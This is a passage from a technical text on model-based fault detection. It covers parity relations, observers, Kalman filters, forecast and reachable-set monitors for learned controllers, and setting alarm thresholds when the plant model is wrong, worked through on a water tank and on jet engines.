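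Counting equations and unknowns requires knowing which quantities appear in each equation, but not the coefficients, so engineers can do it before calibrating the model. Jung (2019) did this for a simulated pair of connected tanks with eight equations and four unknowns in *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals*. Three of the equations contain only two unknowns, the first tank's level and outflow, so they provide a residual for that tank alone. With seven residuals from different groups of equations, an ideal diagnosis could trace most faults to a single equation.

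The total surplus of equations over unknowns can mislead in a larger plant, because extra equations in one part don't help to check another. *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (Jung, 2020) lists 94 equations and 90 unknowns for the air flow through a turbocharged car engine. A program found 144 minimal redundant groups of equations, each of which loses its redundancy if any equation is removed. Ten of the 94 equations are in none of these groups, so no residual can test them with that engine's sensors.

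### Parity relations

A parity relation combines readings and commands from a short window of time so that the plant's unknown state cancels. Mazzoleni, in *Fault diagnosis II*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Bergamo, derives it by stacking $s+1$ successive readings in a vector $Y$ and the corresponding commands in a vector $U$. In a healthy linear plant without noise,

$$Y = H_o x + H_u U,$$

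where $x$ is the state at the start of the window and the matrices $H_o$ and $H_u$ come from the plant model. The engineer then finds a nonzero row vector $v$ for which $vH_o = 0$ and computes

$$r = v\,(Y - H_u U).$$

Such a vector always exists when $s$ is at least the number of state variables. The tank has one state variable, its level, so two readings are enough. The vector $v = (-1, 1)$ subtracts the earlier reading from the later one. With the metered demand as a second known input, the result is the mass-balance residual. A window of eleven readings with $v = (-1, 0, \ldots, 0, 1)$ gives the ten-minute sum that revealed the 2% pump loss.

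Parity relations suit plants with few state variables and a good model. They need only linear algebra, and each reading stops affecting the residual once it leaves the window. The main drawback, as Mazzoleni notes, is that the computer must store the whole window.

The same algebra can remove an unmeasured disturbance if the plant has enough sensors, but it may also remove information the engineer needs to detect a fault. In Mazzoleni's example, an electric motor has an unknown load and a second speed sensor that reads 0.99 times the first. The second sensor makes it possible to find a $v$ that cancels the load. At each of three sampling times, the coefficients in this $v$ subtract 0.99 times the first reading from the second. The residual therefore only compares the two speed sensors. It no longer depends on the motor's command, so it would not reveal a weak motor.

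### Observers

An observer keeps a running estimate of the level, $\hat{h}$, and corrects it with each new reading. Each minute it makes a prediction $p$, computes the residual and moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading:

$$p(k) = \hat{h}(k-1) + 1.2\,\bigl(0.1\,u(k-1) - d(k-1)\bigr),$$

$$r(k) = y(k) - p(k), \qquad \hat{h}(k) = p(k) + L\,r(k).$$

The gain $L$ sets the size of the correction. With $L = 1$, the estimate is reset to each reading, and the residual reduces to the mass-balance residual. With $L = 0$, there is no correction, and the observer is just the bare simulation, whose errors keep accumulating.

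Suppose $L = 0.2$ and the pump loses 20% of its flow at a command of 0.5. Each minute the level falls 12 mm further than the model predicts. The residual is −12 mm after the first minute, but the observer corrects only a fifth of that error, and the rest carries over into the next prediction. The residual grows until each correction equals the 12 mm of error added per minute, when $0.2\,r = -12$ mm, or $r = -60$ mm. After $n$ minutes it is $-60\,(1 - 0.8^n)$ mm, which is about −40 mm after five minutes and −54 mm after ten. If the controller masks the fault by raising the command to 0.625, the residual settles at −75 mm.

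The noise doesn't grow in the same way, because errors in successive readings are independent and partly cancel. For a gauge with noise $\sigma$ and an exact model, the standard deviation of the residual is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{2-L}},$$

which is 2.1 mm for $L = 0.2$ and 2.8 mm for $L = 1$. At the lower gain, the settled residual is about 28 times the noise, compared with about 4 times at $L = 1$.

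This makes the fault much easier to distinguish from noise, but not from a constant model error, which the observer also magnifies by $1/L$. The table repeats the calculation for three observer gains and adds a healthy pump that delivers 1% more than its rating.

| Gain $L$ | 20% pump loss | Noise | Healthy pump, 1% above its rating | Time to reach 90% of the final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12 mm | 2.8 mm | +0.6 mm | 1 minute |
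| 0.2 | −60 mm | 2.1 mm | +3 mm | about 10 minutes |
| 0.05 | −240 mm | 2.0 mm | +12 mm | about 45 minutes |

The fault is 20 times the model error in every row. Lowering the gain therefore helps until model error outweighs noise. Lowering it further only delays the alarm. At $L = 0.05$, the harmless 1% model error gives a residual six times the noise.

A low gain also helps detect a sudden gauge slip of 50 mm, which causes only a single spike in the mass-balance residual. The residual computed with $L = 0.2$ starts at 50 mm and shrinks by a fifth each minute, so it exceeds three times the noise for ten readings. Slow gauge drift remains hidden, since a drift of 10 mm a day produces a residual of only 0.035 mm.

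Engineers usually choose an observer when the computer should store only the latest estimate, or when they want to adjust how quickly the residual responds. According to Mazzoleni, the observer's correction also makes it more robust to model errors. That is true compared with a bare simulation, but in the tank the mass-balance residual contains less model error than the residual of any observer with $L < 1$.

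No general rule exists for choosing a gain that keeps the estimate stable when the plant is nonlinear. Nyberg and Frisk suggest replacing the equations with a linear approximation around one operating point and choosing a gain that keeps the estimate stable there. This should work near that point, but a learned controller may take the plant far from it.

### Kalman filter innovations

A Kalman filter is an observer that calculates its own gain from two variances. $R$ is the variance of the gauge's noise, and $Q$ is the variance of the unpredictable part of the level's change in one minute. If $P$ is the variance of the error in the current estimate, the filter computes

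$$P^- = P + Q, \qquad K = \frac{P^-}{P^- + R}, \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1-K)\,P^-,$$

and uses $K$ in place of $L$. Engineers call its residual the innovation, and the filter's own estimate of the innovation's variance is $P^- + R$.

For the tank, $R$ is 4 mm². The gain settles at 0.2 if $Q$ is 0.2 mm². That $Q$ corresponds to random level changes of about 0.45 mm a minute, or an unexplained flow of 0.4 litres per second. The innovation's standard deviation is then 2.2 mm, slightly above the observer's 2.1 mm because the level now varies at random.

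A Kalman filter is worth choosing mainly because it gives the expected size of the residual at every moment, including just after start-up and after a gap in the readings. If the model and both variances are right, successive innovations are also uncorrelated, which makes later statistical tests simpler. For nonlinear plants, the extended Kalman filter linearizes the model around its latest estimate at every step, so it isn't limited to one working point.

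$Q$ is often hard to measure, and engineers may raise it to allow for a poor model. Raising $Q$ to 4 mm² in the tank increases the gain to about 0.62. The innovation under the 20% pump loss then settles at only −19 mm, with noise of 3.2 mm. The filter now tolerates more model error because it absorbs much of the fault as ordinary variation.

### Parameter estimation

Parameter estimation fits a physical coefficient to recent data and compares it with its healthy value. For the tank, let $\theta$ be the fraction of its rated flow that the pump delivers, so that $\theta = 1$ when it is healthy. The part of the level change that the pump must explain is

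$$z(k) = y(k+1) - y(k) + 1.2\,d(k),$$

and the model predicts $z(k) = 0.12\,\theta\,u(k)$. The least-squares estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum 0.12\,u(k)\,z(k)}{\sum \bigl(0.12\,u(k)\bigr)^2}.$$

With the worn pump, $\hat{\theta}$ is close to 0.8. After ten minutes at half speed, the estimate's standard deviation is about 0.005, so the fault is easy to detect. Maintenance staff can also use the estimate to see how much capacity the pump has lost, which they can't do with a residual in millimetres.

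The estimate is less precise when the commanded pump speed is low. At a tenth of full speed, its standard deviation after ten minutes is about 0.024, and with the pump off there is no estimate. Nyberg and Frisk therefore recommend scaling the deviation by the strength of the input, so that a weak input doesn't cause extra false alarms.

They also warn that an estimate can work very well for the fault it was designed to detect and badly for others. For example, the leak of 10 litres per second also gives $\hat{\theta} = 0.8$ at half speed, although the pump is healthy. Estimating the leak as a second parameter would distinguish it from a pump fault, but only if the command varies enough, which feedback often prevents.

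An observer can estimate $\theta$ continuously if the engineer adds $\theta$ to the state as a constant. When the pump wears, $\hat{\theta}$ moves to 0.8 and the residual returns to zero, because the model now includes the fault. The engineer therefore has to monitor the estimate as well as the residual.

### Static checks in power control rooms

Some plants settle so quickly that a check can ignore their dynamics and compare only readings taken at the same moment. Nyberg and Frisk call this static redundancy. Power networks are the best-known case because their flows settle within a fraction of a second after most changes, and control rooms typically collect readings every few seconds.

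The standard method is state estimation. The state $x$ consists of the voltages at the network's nodes, and the network equations $h_i(x)$ give the value that each meter should show. A program finds the state that minimises

$$J(x) = \sum_i \left(\frac{z_i - h_i(x)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2,$$

where $z_i$ is a meter's reading and $\sigma_i$ its usual error. What remains between each reading and its fitted value, $z_i - h_i(\hat{x})$, is the measurement residual. If the equations are right and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the minimum of $J$ averages the number of readings minus the number of unknowns.

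Ignoring losses, the flows into and out of a substation should balance. In one example, a substation has one incoming line and two outgoing lines. The meters read 100 MW in, and 62 and 32 MW out, each with a usual error of 1 MW, so 6 MW is missing. The best fit spreads the mismatch evenly and gives 98, 64 and 34 MW, with residuals of +2, −2 and −2. $J$ is 12, compared with an expected value of 1, so something is almost certainly wrong. But with only one redundant equation, all three residuals are the same size, and we can't tell from them which meter is bad. Real networks have many more meters, and often one residual stands out after the program allows for each meter's influence on the fit.

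State estimation doesn't use commands. If a generator delivers less than its controller ordered, the real flows change, accurate meters record the change, and the flows still balance. The measurement residuals stay small, so state estimation can test the meters and the network model but not the generators or their controllers. It also misses errors that together satisfy the equations. For example, if the incoming meter and one outgoing meter both read 5 MW too high, the balance still holds.

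### Checking the residual on healthy data

A new residual needs to be tested on data recorded when the plant was known to be healthy, preferably data not used to build the model. The residual's average should be near zero, and its scatter should match the calculated noise. Neither should change with the command, the demand or the season.

Averaging residuals makes it easier to detect steady errors that are too small to see in a single residual. In the tank, a pump running at half speed with a flow 1% above its rating adds 0.6 mm to each mass-balance residual. Over an hour these errors add up to 36 mm, while the noise in the sum is still 2.8 mm. Plotting the residual against the command then helps to show whether the cause is the pump's rating or an unmetered outflow.

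The engineer can then correct the pump's coefficient. But if the pump was already worn during the "healthy" period, the correction builds that wear into the model, and the residual won't show it. A simple way to check for this is to compare the fitted coefficient with the manufacturer's pump curve. The range of commands and demands in the trial becomes the calibrated range. The engineer sets the alarm threshold for the residual separately.

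### Grey-box residuals

Physics often determines which quantities affect one another without giving the exact relation. A pump's flow depends on its speed, but real pumps don't follow a straight line. Mazzoleni distinguishes three kinds of model: a white-box model comes entirely from physics, a grey-box model has a structure from physics and coefficients from data, and a black-box model takes both from data. For the tank, a grey-box model could be

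$$h(k+1) = h(k) + 1.2\,\bigl(\varphi(u(k)) - d(k)\bigr),$$

with a small neural network $\varphi$ for the pump's flow. The network cannot change the mass balance or the effect of demand.

Car makers have long used a simple version. Nyberg and Frisk describe a common check in production cars that estimates the air flow into the cylinders from manifold pressure and engine speed. Because the physics is complicated, the estimate usually comes from a lookup table with inputs determined by physics and entries that can come from data. If the measured air flow differs much from the estimate, a sensor is faulty or air is leaking.

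Jung extended this idea to the whole air path of an engine on a test bench. Neural networks replaced the unknown functions, and the redundant groups of equations determined each network's inputs, the state variables it carried from one step to the next, and the sensor it predicted. Only 17 of the 144 groups could take the form of a simulation that predicts a sensor reading. Jung also left out the networks that would predict slowly changing quantities such as temperatures, because these varied too little in the training data.

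The engine followed a standard driving cycle. Jung trained the networks only on fault-free data, in 19 stretches of 30 seconds each. To create sensor faults, Jung altered readings inside the engine's control unit by up to 20% while the engine was running, so the controller reacted to the false readings. This makes the test more realistic than changing a recording afterwards. Jung also tested a leak in the intake.

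Each network was best at detecting a fault in the sensor it predicted. Three of the four residuals Jung examined in detail hardly responded to a faulty air-flow sensor, whatever the size of the error. When Jung combined all four in a two-dimensional plot, every fault separated from the healthy data. Most faults also separated from one another, but the leak overlapped with a fault in the manifold pressure sensor, which is in the same part of the engine. Adding up small deviations over time revealed some faults that single samples barely showed.

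These results are encouraging, but they come from one engine and a handful of faults. Jung reports no comparison with a pure physics model or an unstructured network on the same data, so it is hard to tell how much the physical structure contributed. The residuals also had small offsets, probably from wrong starting values. To correct them, Jung took each residual's median over the start of the recording and subtracted it, assuming no fault was present yet. This correction would hide a fault that was already there.

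Errors also accumulated in the earlier two-tank study. One of its residuals used a network to predict a tank's level from its inflow and measured outflow, so the network had to add up flows as the water tank's model does. The trained network predicted poorly, so Jung added a small correction from the measured level, with a gain of 0.01, which in effect made the network an observer.

Fitting a model to data makes its alarms ambiguous. Jung points out in the engine study that a large residual may mean a fault, or a healthy engine running in conditions that the training data didn't cover. Suppose the tank's pump never ran above 0.8 while $\varphi$ was being fitted. If a burst main then requires full speed, $\varphi$ has to extrapolate, and a healthy pump could cause an alarm during the emergency. The physical structure limits this problem, because demand still enters through the mass balance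 and only the pump term is uncertain.

Engineers also have to be careful about which signals they use to fit the model. In an aircraft actuator project that Mazzoleni reports, engineers deliberately damaged the ball screws until the mechanism began to jam briefly. The residual came from a model fitted between the requested and measured positions. Such a model includes the controller, so retraining the controller could change the model, as it could change the line that Baldo and colleagues fitted. It is safer to fit the model from the executed command instead of the requested position.

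### The forecast check

Every residual so far compares a prediction with a reading that has already arrived. The forecast check instead starts from the present state and applies the plant model repeatedly:

$$x(j+1) = f\bigl(x(j),\, \pi(x(j), d(j)),\, d(j)\bigr).$$

Here $f$ is the plant model, $\pi$ is a copy of the learned controller and $d$ is the expected disturbance. The check raises an alarm if the forecast crosses a safety limit within a chosen time, called the horizon. The copy repeats the controller's bad decisions, which made it useless for judging commands in the input residual, but here it lets us predict how those decisions will affect the plant.

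If the command and demand stay constant, the tank needs no simulation. The time until it reaches the lower limit, in minutes, is

$$T = \frac{h - 0.5}{1.2\,(d - 0.1u)}$$

whenever demand exceeds the pump's flow. The table gives this time from the normal level of 3 m, then repeats the calculation with demand 10% higher and lower.

| Situation | Demand (m³/s) | Command | Time to lower limit | With demand uncertain by 10% |
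|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst main, pump stopped | 0.12 | 0 | 17 minutes | 16 to 19 minutes |
| Burst main, full pumping | 0.12 | 1 | 104 minutes | 65 to 260 minutes |
| Burst main, full pumping, worn pump | 0.12 | 1 | 52 minutes | 40 to 74 minutes |
| Bad command in a familiar state | 0.06 | 0.3 | 69 minutes | 58 to 87 minutes |

With a 30-minute horizon, the check raises an alarm immediately if the controller stops the pump after the burst, but not if it sets it to full speed. The novelty detector that monitors demand cannot distinguish these two cases.

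The bad command in a familiar state takes longer to detect. With a 30-minute horizon, the alarm comes about 39 minutes after the error and leaves 30 minutes to respond. An ordinary low-level alarm at 1 m would leave 14. With a 60-minute horizon, the alarm comes about 10 minutes after the error. The horizon should therefore be at least as long as operators or a backup system need to correct the problem.

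A wrong forecast is also more likely to cause a false alarm over a longer horizon. A good controller may let the tank fall during the day and refill it at night, when electricity is cheaper. A forecast that holds the present command constant would miss the refill and raise an alarm. A forecast that uses a copy of the network can include the refill if the copy receives realistic future inputs, such as the time of day and the expected demand.

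Model error matters less in the forecast check than in the residual. The 1% pump error that showed up clearly in the observer shifts a one-hour forecast at half speed by only 36 mm, while the normal level is 2.5 m above the lower limit. Uncertain demand matters more, especially when inflow nearly equals outflow. With the pump stopped, a 10% change in demand shifts the predicted time to reach a limit by only a minute or two. With full pumping, the level depends on the small difference between two large flows, and the same uncertainty gives times from about one hour to more than four. Coblin and colleagues found that forecasts with a learned plant model may also collapse over many steps.

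The forecast also relies on the plant residual to reveal faults in the plant or its sensors that would make the forecast wrong. If the pump has lost 20% of its flow and the model doesn't account for the loss, the forecast for full pumping is 104 minutes when it should be 52. If the gauge has frozen at 3 m while the real level is 1.5 m, the forecast with the pump stopped is 17 minutes when only 7 remain. The residual can reveal both faults, though it may reveal the frozen gauge only while the predicted level is changing.

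### Reachable-set monitors

A forecast that uses a few demand values covers only a few possible futures. When the tank's command is constant, the outcomes for the highest and lowest demands bound the outcomes for every demand in between. With a neural network in the loop, those bounds may not hold, because the network might respond badly to some intermediate demand. A reachable-set monitor instead calculates a region that contains every state the plant could reach within the horizon.

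Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, built such a monitor for neural controllers. It checks a barrier function $B$, a formula that is negative in every unsafe state and at least zero in every permitted starting state. Wherever $B$ is at least zero, it must also satisfy

$$\dot{B} + \alpha(B) \ge 0,$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. This means that the plant may approach the unsafe region, but more and more slowly, and it may not cross the boundary.

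For the tank, $B = h - 0.5$ is a natural candidate. If $\alpha(B) = B/60$, with time in minutes, the condition allows the level to fall by at most one sixtieth of the remaining depth per minute, so the tank must be at least 60 minutes from the limit at its present rate of fall. This is the forecast check with a constant command and a 60-minute horizon, written as a condition on the current state.

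Proving such a condition for every possible state quickly becomes impractical. In a simple grid test, the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so 100 points per variable means a trillion points for six variables. Henzinger and colleagues instead check only the region that the plant could reach soon. If the required warning time is $h$ and readings arrive every $\varepsilon$ seconds, their monitor checks a period of $h + 2\varepsilon$ and must finish within $\varepsilon$, so that it can warn of a possible violation before it happens. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, they report timely detection with little extra computation.

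Their monitor doesn't need access to the controller, which is convenient when a supplier keeps the network secret. But without information about the controller, it has to allow for every possible command, including, in the tank, stopping the pump at any moment. At the ordinary demand of 0.08, a full tank at 3 m could reach the lower limit in 26 minutes, so a monitor with a 30-minute horizon would raise an alarm even while a good controller held the level steady. A copy of the network, or a reliable bound on how fast its commands can change, would shrink the region of states the monitor has to consider and allow a longer horizon.

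The guarantee also holds only if the calculated region contains the plant's actual future behavior, which requires a correct plant model or a valid bound on its error. A worn pump can make the model or the bound wrong. For a safety limit on a real tank, the region therefore has to allow for at least the largest loss of pump flow that the plant residual could miss.

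## Setting the threshold when the plant model is wrong

The smallest loss of pump flow that the monitor can detect depends on its threshold, the plant residual at which it raises an alarm. A low threshold catches small faults, but noise can trigger false alarms. If the plant model is exact, engineers can calculate this trade-off and always improve it by waiting for more readings. Extra readings help only up to a limit when the model is wrong.

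### Noise alone

In a healthy tank with an exact plant model, the mass-balance residual contains only noise, with a standard deviation $\sigma_r$ of 2.8 mm. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the residual exceeds a threshold $J$ in one direction or the other with probability

$$P_{\text{false}} = 2\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{J}{\sigma_r}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. A fault that shifts the residual by $m$ escapes notice in a single reading with a probability of about

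$$P_{\text{miss}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{J - |m|}{\sigma_r}\right).$$

The table applies both formulas to the tank, with a reading every minute and the pump at half speed.

| Threshold | False alarms | Chance that one reading misses a 20% pump loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 mm (2 standard deviations) | 66 a day | 1% |
| 8.5 mm (3 standard deviations) | 4 a day | 11% |
| 13.5 mm (4.8 standard deviations) | 1 a year | 70% |

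Even the highest threshold would catch this fault within a few minutes, because every new reading is another chance to cross it. The figure of one false alarm a year may be too low, though, because it depends on the far tail of the noise distribution, and real gauges produce extreme readings more often than a normal distribution predicts. A long record of fault-free operation is a better guide to the rate of rare false alarms.

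How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. *On Threshold Optimization in Fault Tolerant Systems* (Gustafsson, Åslund and colleagues, 2008) considers a system that switches to a backup after every alarm. The system can fail if the detector misses a fault, or if the backup breaks down after an alarm. Suppose the tank has a dangerous fault once in 1,000 days, and its backup breaks down once in every 100 switches. With four false alarms a day, the backup would cause about 40 failures in 1,000 days, so the operator would be better off without a monitor.

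When a plant has several residuals, engineers often combine them into one number. If $r$ is a vector of $n$ residuals and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of their noise, then in a healthy plant

$$S = r^{T}\Sigma^{-1}r$$

follows a chi-square distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom. Its average is $n$, and standard tables give the threshold for any chosen false-alarm rate.

Merrill, DeLaat and Bruton (1987), in *Advanced Detection, Isolation, and Accommodation of Sensor Failures*, built a monitor on this statistic for the F100 turbofan engine. It ran six Kalman filters in parallel. One used all five engine sensors, and each of the others left out a different sensor. A bad sensor corrupts every filter that uses it, so the filter without it fits the data best. The monitor declared a sensor faulty if leaving it out lowered $S$ by more than the threshold.

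The chi-square test also works on successive readings. Innovations from a well-tuned Kalman filter are uncorrelated, so engineers can square ten of them, divide each square by its expected variance and add the results. In a healthy tank, this sum exceeds 29.6 one time in 1,000. It falls below 1.5 just as rarely, so a lower limit can catch a gauge that has frozen and no longer shows noise.

Squaring the innovations discards their signs, which makes the test less sensitive to a fault that shifts them all in the same direction. A shift of one standard deviation in every innovation raises the average sum of squares from 10 to 20, well below the threshold of 29.6. Adding the ten innovations without squaring them would give a total that averages more than three standard deviations from zero.

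A cumulative-sum test keeps the sign and also avoids fixing the length of the window in advance. To look for falling water, it computes

$$g(k) = \max\bigl(0,\; g(k-1) - r(k) - \nu\bigr)$$

and raises an alarm when $g$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $\nu$ pulls $g$ back to zero while the plant is healthy. After a fault starts, $g$ climbs by the size of the shift minus $\nu$ each minute. A second copy with the opposite sign looks for rising water.

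With $\nu = 0.5$ mm and $h = 13$ mm, noise causes at most about one false alarm a year in the tank. A leak that lowers the level by 1 mm a minute, or about 0.8 litres per second, typically sets off the alarm within 20 minutes. A single reading could not reveal such a leak, because the shift is only about a third of the noise.

### Adding model error

Now let $D$ be the difference between the real plant's response to commands and the plant model's. The plant obeys $y = (G + D)u + f$, and the subtraction that used to remove the command leaves

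$$r = M(Du + f).$$

A healthy plant, with $f = 0$, can therefore raise an alarm. The residual also varies with the command again.

If the engineers know the pump's flow only to within 5%, a healthy pump can shift each residual by up to $6u$ mm in either direction, which is 3 mm at half speed and 6 mm at full speed. With a fixed threshold of 8.5 mm, a pump at the top of that range would cause about 38 false alarms a day at half speed and about 270 at full speed, instead of four. If retraining led the network to run the pump faster, false alarms would increase even though the plant had not changed.

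Puig and Simani (2021) write in *Diagnosis and Fault-tolerant Control 1* that this problem gave rise to a field of research on "robust" methods, which aim to tell a fault from model mismatch.

Averaging over more data reduces noise relative to the fault, but it doesn't reduce model error relative to the fault. Over ten minutes, the leak of 1 mm a minute adds up to 10 mm. The noise in the sum is still 2.8 mm and the three-sigma limit still 8.5 mm, so the leak exceeds the limit. But the pump's model error also adds up, to as much as 30 mm. After an hour, the leak has contributed 60 mm and the model error up to 180 mm, so the ratio between them is unchanged.

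The same weakness is more awkward in the cumulative-sum test because bias above the allowance $\nu$ accumulates. If the bias is 3 mm a minute and $\nu$ is 0.5 mm, $g$ climbs by 2.5 mm a minute in a healthy tank and eventually triggers a false alarm. Raising $\nu$ above 3 mm prevents this, but the test may then never detect a leak of 1 mm a minute.

### The smallest fault that is certain to show

Merrill (1988), in *Sensor Failure Detection for Jet Engines*, writes that the one fundamental question of robust detection is how accurate the plant model has to be. For the tank's pump, we can calculate the required accuracy with one line of arithmetic.

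To avoid false alarms, the threshold has to allow for a healthy pump that delivers 95% of the modelled flow. The worst case for detection is a pump that started at 105%. It has to fall below 95% before the monitor can tell that anything is wrong, which is a loss of

$$1 - \frac{0.95}{1.05} = 9.5\%.$$

A smaller loss may still raise an alarm if the pump started near the bottom of the range, but the engineers can't rely on that.

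Noise increases this figure when the window is short. In the table, the threshold is the largest possible model error plus three standard deviations of noise. The loss must exceed the threshold by another three standard deviations to make a miss very unlikely. The pump runs at half speed.

| Length of the sum | Smallest certain loss, exact pump model | Smallest certain loss, pump flow known to 5% |
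|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 28% | 36% |
| 10 minutes | 2.8% | 12% |
| 1 hour | 0.5% | 10% |
| 1 day | 0.02% | 9.5% |

Collecting residuals for long enough reveals almost any steady loss if the model is exact. But when the model has a 5% uncertainty, nearly all the benefit comes in the first hour. After that, the engineers would gain more from measuring the pump's flow more accurately than from collecting another month of residuals.

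The same uncertainty hides leaks. With the pump at half speed, a leak is certain to be detected only if it lowers the level by more than 6 mm a minute, because it may first have to offset 3 mm a minute of excess flow from the pump. A leak of that size loses 5 litres per second, or 432 cubic metres a day, which is almost three times what the tank holds at its normal level.

The forecast check can use a smaller allowance than 9.5%. A pump that has lost 9.5% without an alarm must have started above its modelled flow, so it still delivers about 95% of what the model predicts. Forecasts therefore need to allow for a 5% shortfall, plus any further loss that noise could make undetectable.

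### Thresholds that grow with the command

A fixed threshold has to allow for the largest model error the plant will ever show, so it is needlessly high the rest of the time. *Robust Detection, Isolation, and Accommodation for Sensor Failures* (Emami-Naeini, Akhter and Rock, 1985) introduced the threshold selector, a way to calculate a better threshold. Their longer paper, *Effect of model uncertainty on failure detection* (1988), explains that the selector is an inequality whose solution gives the set of sensor failures that a detector can find. The inequality also gives the best threshold and the size of the smallest detectable failure. Both depend on the bound on model error, the noise, the speed of the detection filters, and the kinds of failure and reference signals the engineer expects. The reference signal matters because it is the target the controller follows, and so it shapes the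 commands.

A simple version for the tank is

$$J(u) = 8.5 + 6u \ \text{mm}$$

for a single residual. For a sum of residuals, the noise term stays at 8.5 mm and the term $6u$ adds up over the window. The monitor computes the threshold from the command that the pump received, so nobody has to predict what the learned controller will do.

The threshold is lowest when the pump is off. Over ten minutes with no pumping, it is 8.5 mm instead of 38.5 mm, and the leak of 1 mm a minute is detectable again. At a night-time demand of 0.02 cubic metres per second, a 1% error in the demand meter would add only 0.24 mm a minute. An operator who suspects a leak should therefore stop the pump for a while and watch the residual.

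Detection is weakest at full speed, where a leak has to exceed 12 mm a minute, or 10 litres per second, to be certain of being detected. At that speed, the tank also has no spare pumping capacity to make up for a leak.

Residuals with memory need thresholds with memory. An observer carries part of each error into the next prediction, so the effect of a high command lingers after the pump slows down. For an observer with gain $L$, the model-error part of the threshold should follow

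$$b(k) = (1-L)\,b(k-1) + 6\,u(k-1).$$

With $L = 0.2$ and the pump at half speed, $b$ settles at 15 mm. After the pump stops, $b$ shrinks by a fifth each minute. *Linear Optimization of Parameters in Dynamic Threshold Generators* applies the same general idea to jet engine sensors. A linear system produces the threshold, and an algorithm chooses the system's parameters so that the threshold stays above the residual whenever the engine is healthy.

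Merrill and colleagues arrived at a cruder version by trial and error. They first set the F100 threshold from the chi-square distribution and then raised it to allow for model error. Early tests showed that errors during transients, when the engine was changing speed, determined how high the threshold had to be. The result was too high for steady running. They therefore let the threshold $\lambda$ expand only during a transient:

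$$\lambda = \lambda_{ss}\,(1 + e), \qquad \tau \dot{e} + e = m.$$

Here $\lambda_{ss}$ is the steady-state threshold and $\tau$ is 2 seconds. The signal $m$ is 4.5 during a transient and zero otherwise.

Letting the threshold rise during transients allowed Merrill and colleagues to cut its steady-state value to 40% of the old fixed threshold. In a long transient, it grows to 5.5 times its steady value, or 2.2 times the fixed threshold. A small sensor failure during hard acceleration is therefore harder to detect than it was with the fixed threshold, but it becomes easier to detect a few seconds after the engine settles. Merrill and colleagues chose the threshold's constants by experiment on a real-time simulation of the engine. *A Real Time Microcomputer Implementation of Sensor Failure Detection for Turbofan Engines* (DeLaat and Merrill, 1989) reports that the algorithm was later demonstrated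 on a full-scale F100.

### Cancelling the error

Engineers can sometimes cancel an unknown influence instead of allowing for it in the threshold, as Mazzoleni's parity relation cancelled the electric motor's load. This is called decoupling of unknown inputs. If the influence $w$ enters the measurements through a known matrix $E$, the residual contains $MEw$, and the engineers look for a combination of residuals that gives zero when applied to $ME$. They need more independent measurements than unknown influences, and they can no longer detect any fault that enters the measurements in the same way as $w$.

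The tank has only one level gauge, and an error in the pump's flow changes the level exactly as a leak does, so cancelling the effect of the error would also cancel the effect of the leak. Adding a flow meter on the pump's outlet makes smaller leaks detectable. If the meter is accurate to 1%, a mass balance that uses the metered flow has a bias of at most 0.6 mm a minute with the pump at half speed. The smallest leak that is certain to show falls from 5 litres per second to 1. This residual can't reveal a worn pump. Comparing metered with commanded flow can, but that comparison still contains the full 5% uncertainty.

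Merrill describes a systematic way to make such choices. Engineers start with a set of possible plant models and their probabilities, then rank the parity relations by how well they hold when the model is wrong. They keep the most reliable ones and check which failures these can detect and tell apart. If these relations miss a failure or can't tell it apart from another, the engineers add a less reliable relation. For the tank, they would rank the mass balance with metered flow first, then add the comparison with commanded flow because nothing else detects pump wear.

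### Worst-case bounds

Set-based methods assume that every uncertain quantity lies within known limits and work out which measurements a healthy plant could produce. A reading outside that set means either something is broken or one of the limits is wrong.

These methods can do better than the 9.5% limit if the unknown error is constant. Suppose the pump delivers a fixed but unknown multiple of its modelled flow, between 0.95 and 1.05, and the gauge is never wrong by more than 10 mm, or five standard deviations. After an hour at half speed, a healthy pump should have raised the level by about 3,600 mm, and the readings at the start and end of the hour can add at most 20 mm of error to the measured rise. The readings therefore determine the multiple to within 0.56%. If the pump then suddenly loses 2% of its flow, no single multiple will fit all the readings within about 75 minutes of the loss.

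The weak point is the assumption that the multiple is constant. A healthy pump's flow also changes with water temperature and supply pressure, so the set would eventually become empty with nothing broken. The engineers can let the multiple drift by a small amount each day, but they would then miss a fault that develops within that allowance. Wider limits on the gauge error have a similar effect. The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the actual drift and gauge error stay within the limits. Generous limits make that more likely, but the test then detects very little.

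### Recalibration

The most direct remedy for a wrong model is to correct its coefficients. This is worth doing once, with a healthy pump and an independent flow measurement, but doing it automatically and often is dangerous.

Suppose a program estimates the pump's coefficient every day and moves the model a tenth of the way towards the new estimate, while the pump loses 0.1% of its original flow each day. The model lags the pump by about 1%, so at half speed the residual settles at −0.6 mm, far below any threshold. After 200 days the pump has lost 20% of its flow, but the residual is still small because recalibration has built most of the loss into the model. If the same loss had happened overnight, the residual would have been −12 mm and revealed the fault within minutes.

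A slower update would leave a larger residual, but it would also take longer to correct for harmless changes. It is better to keep the original coefficient and set a second threshold on the total change from it. In this example, a limit of 5% would raise an alarm after about two months. The program should also stop updating the model while an alarm is active, so that it does not fit the model to the fault under investigation.

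An early study of jet engines shows how closely removing model bias from residuals resembles removing the signs of a fault. Merrill recounts that Leininger showed that an inaccurate model biases the residuals, then used Student's *t*-test, a standard test for a nonzero average, to identify and subtract those biases. In a simulated engine with dynamics altered by 10%, the method removed the bias and also tracked a drifting sensor. But when the sensor error slowly swung back and forth, the detector alternately declared the sensor failed and healed, although it had not recovered.

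### The edge of the calibrated range

The 5% uncertainty holds only over the range where engineers have checked it. Suppose they calibrated the pump model at commands between 0.2 and 0.8, where the flow is nearly proportional to the command. At higher speeds the real pump's flow curve flattens, and at full speed the pump delivers 15% less than the model predicts. Then a main bursts, demand rises to 0.12 cubic metres per second, and the learned controller correctly runs the pump at full speed.

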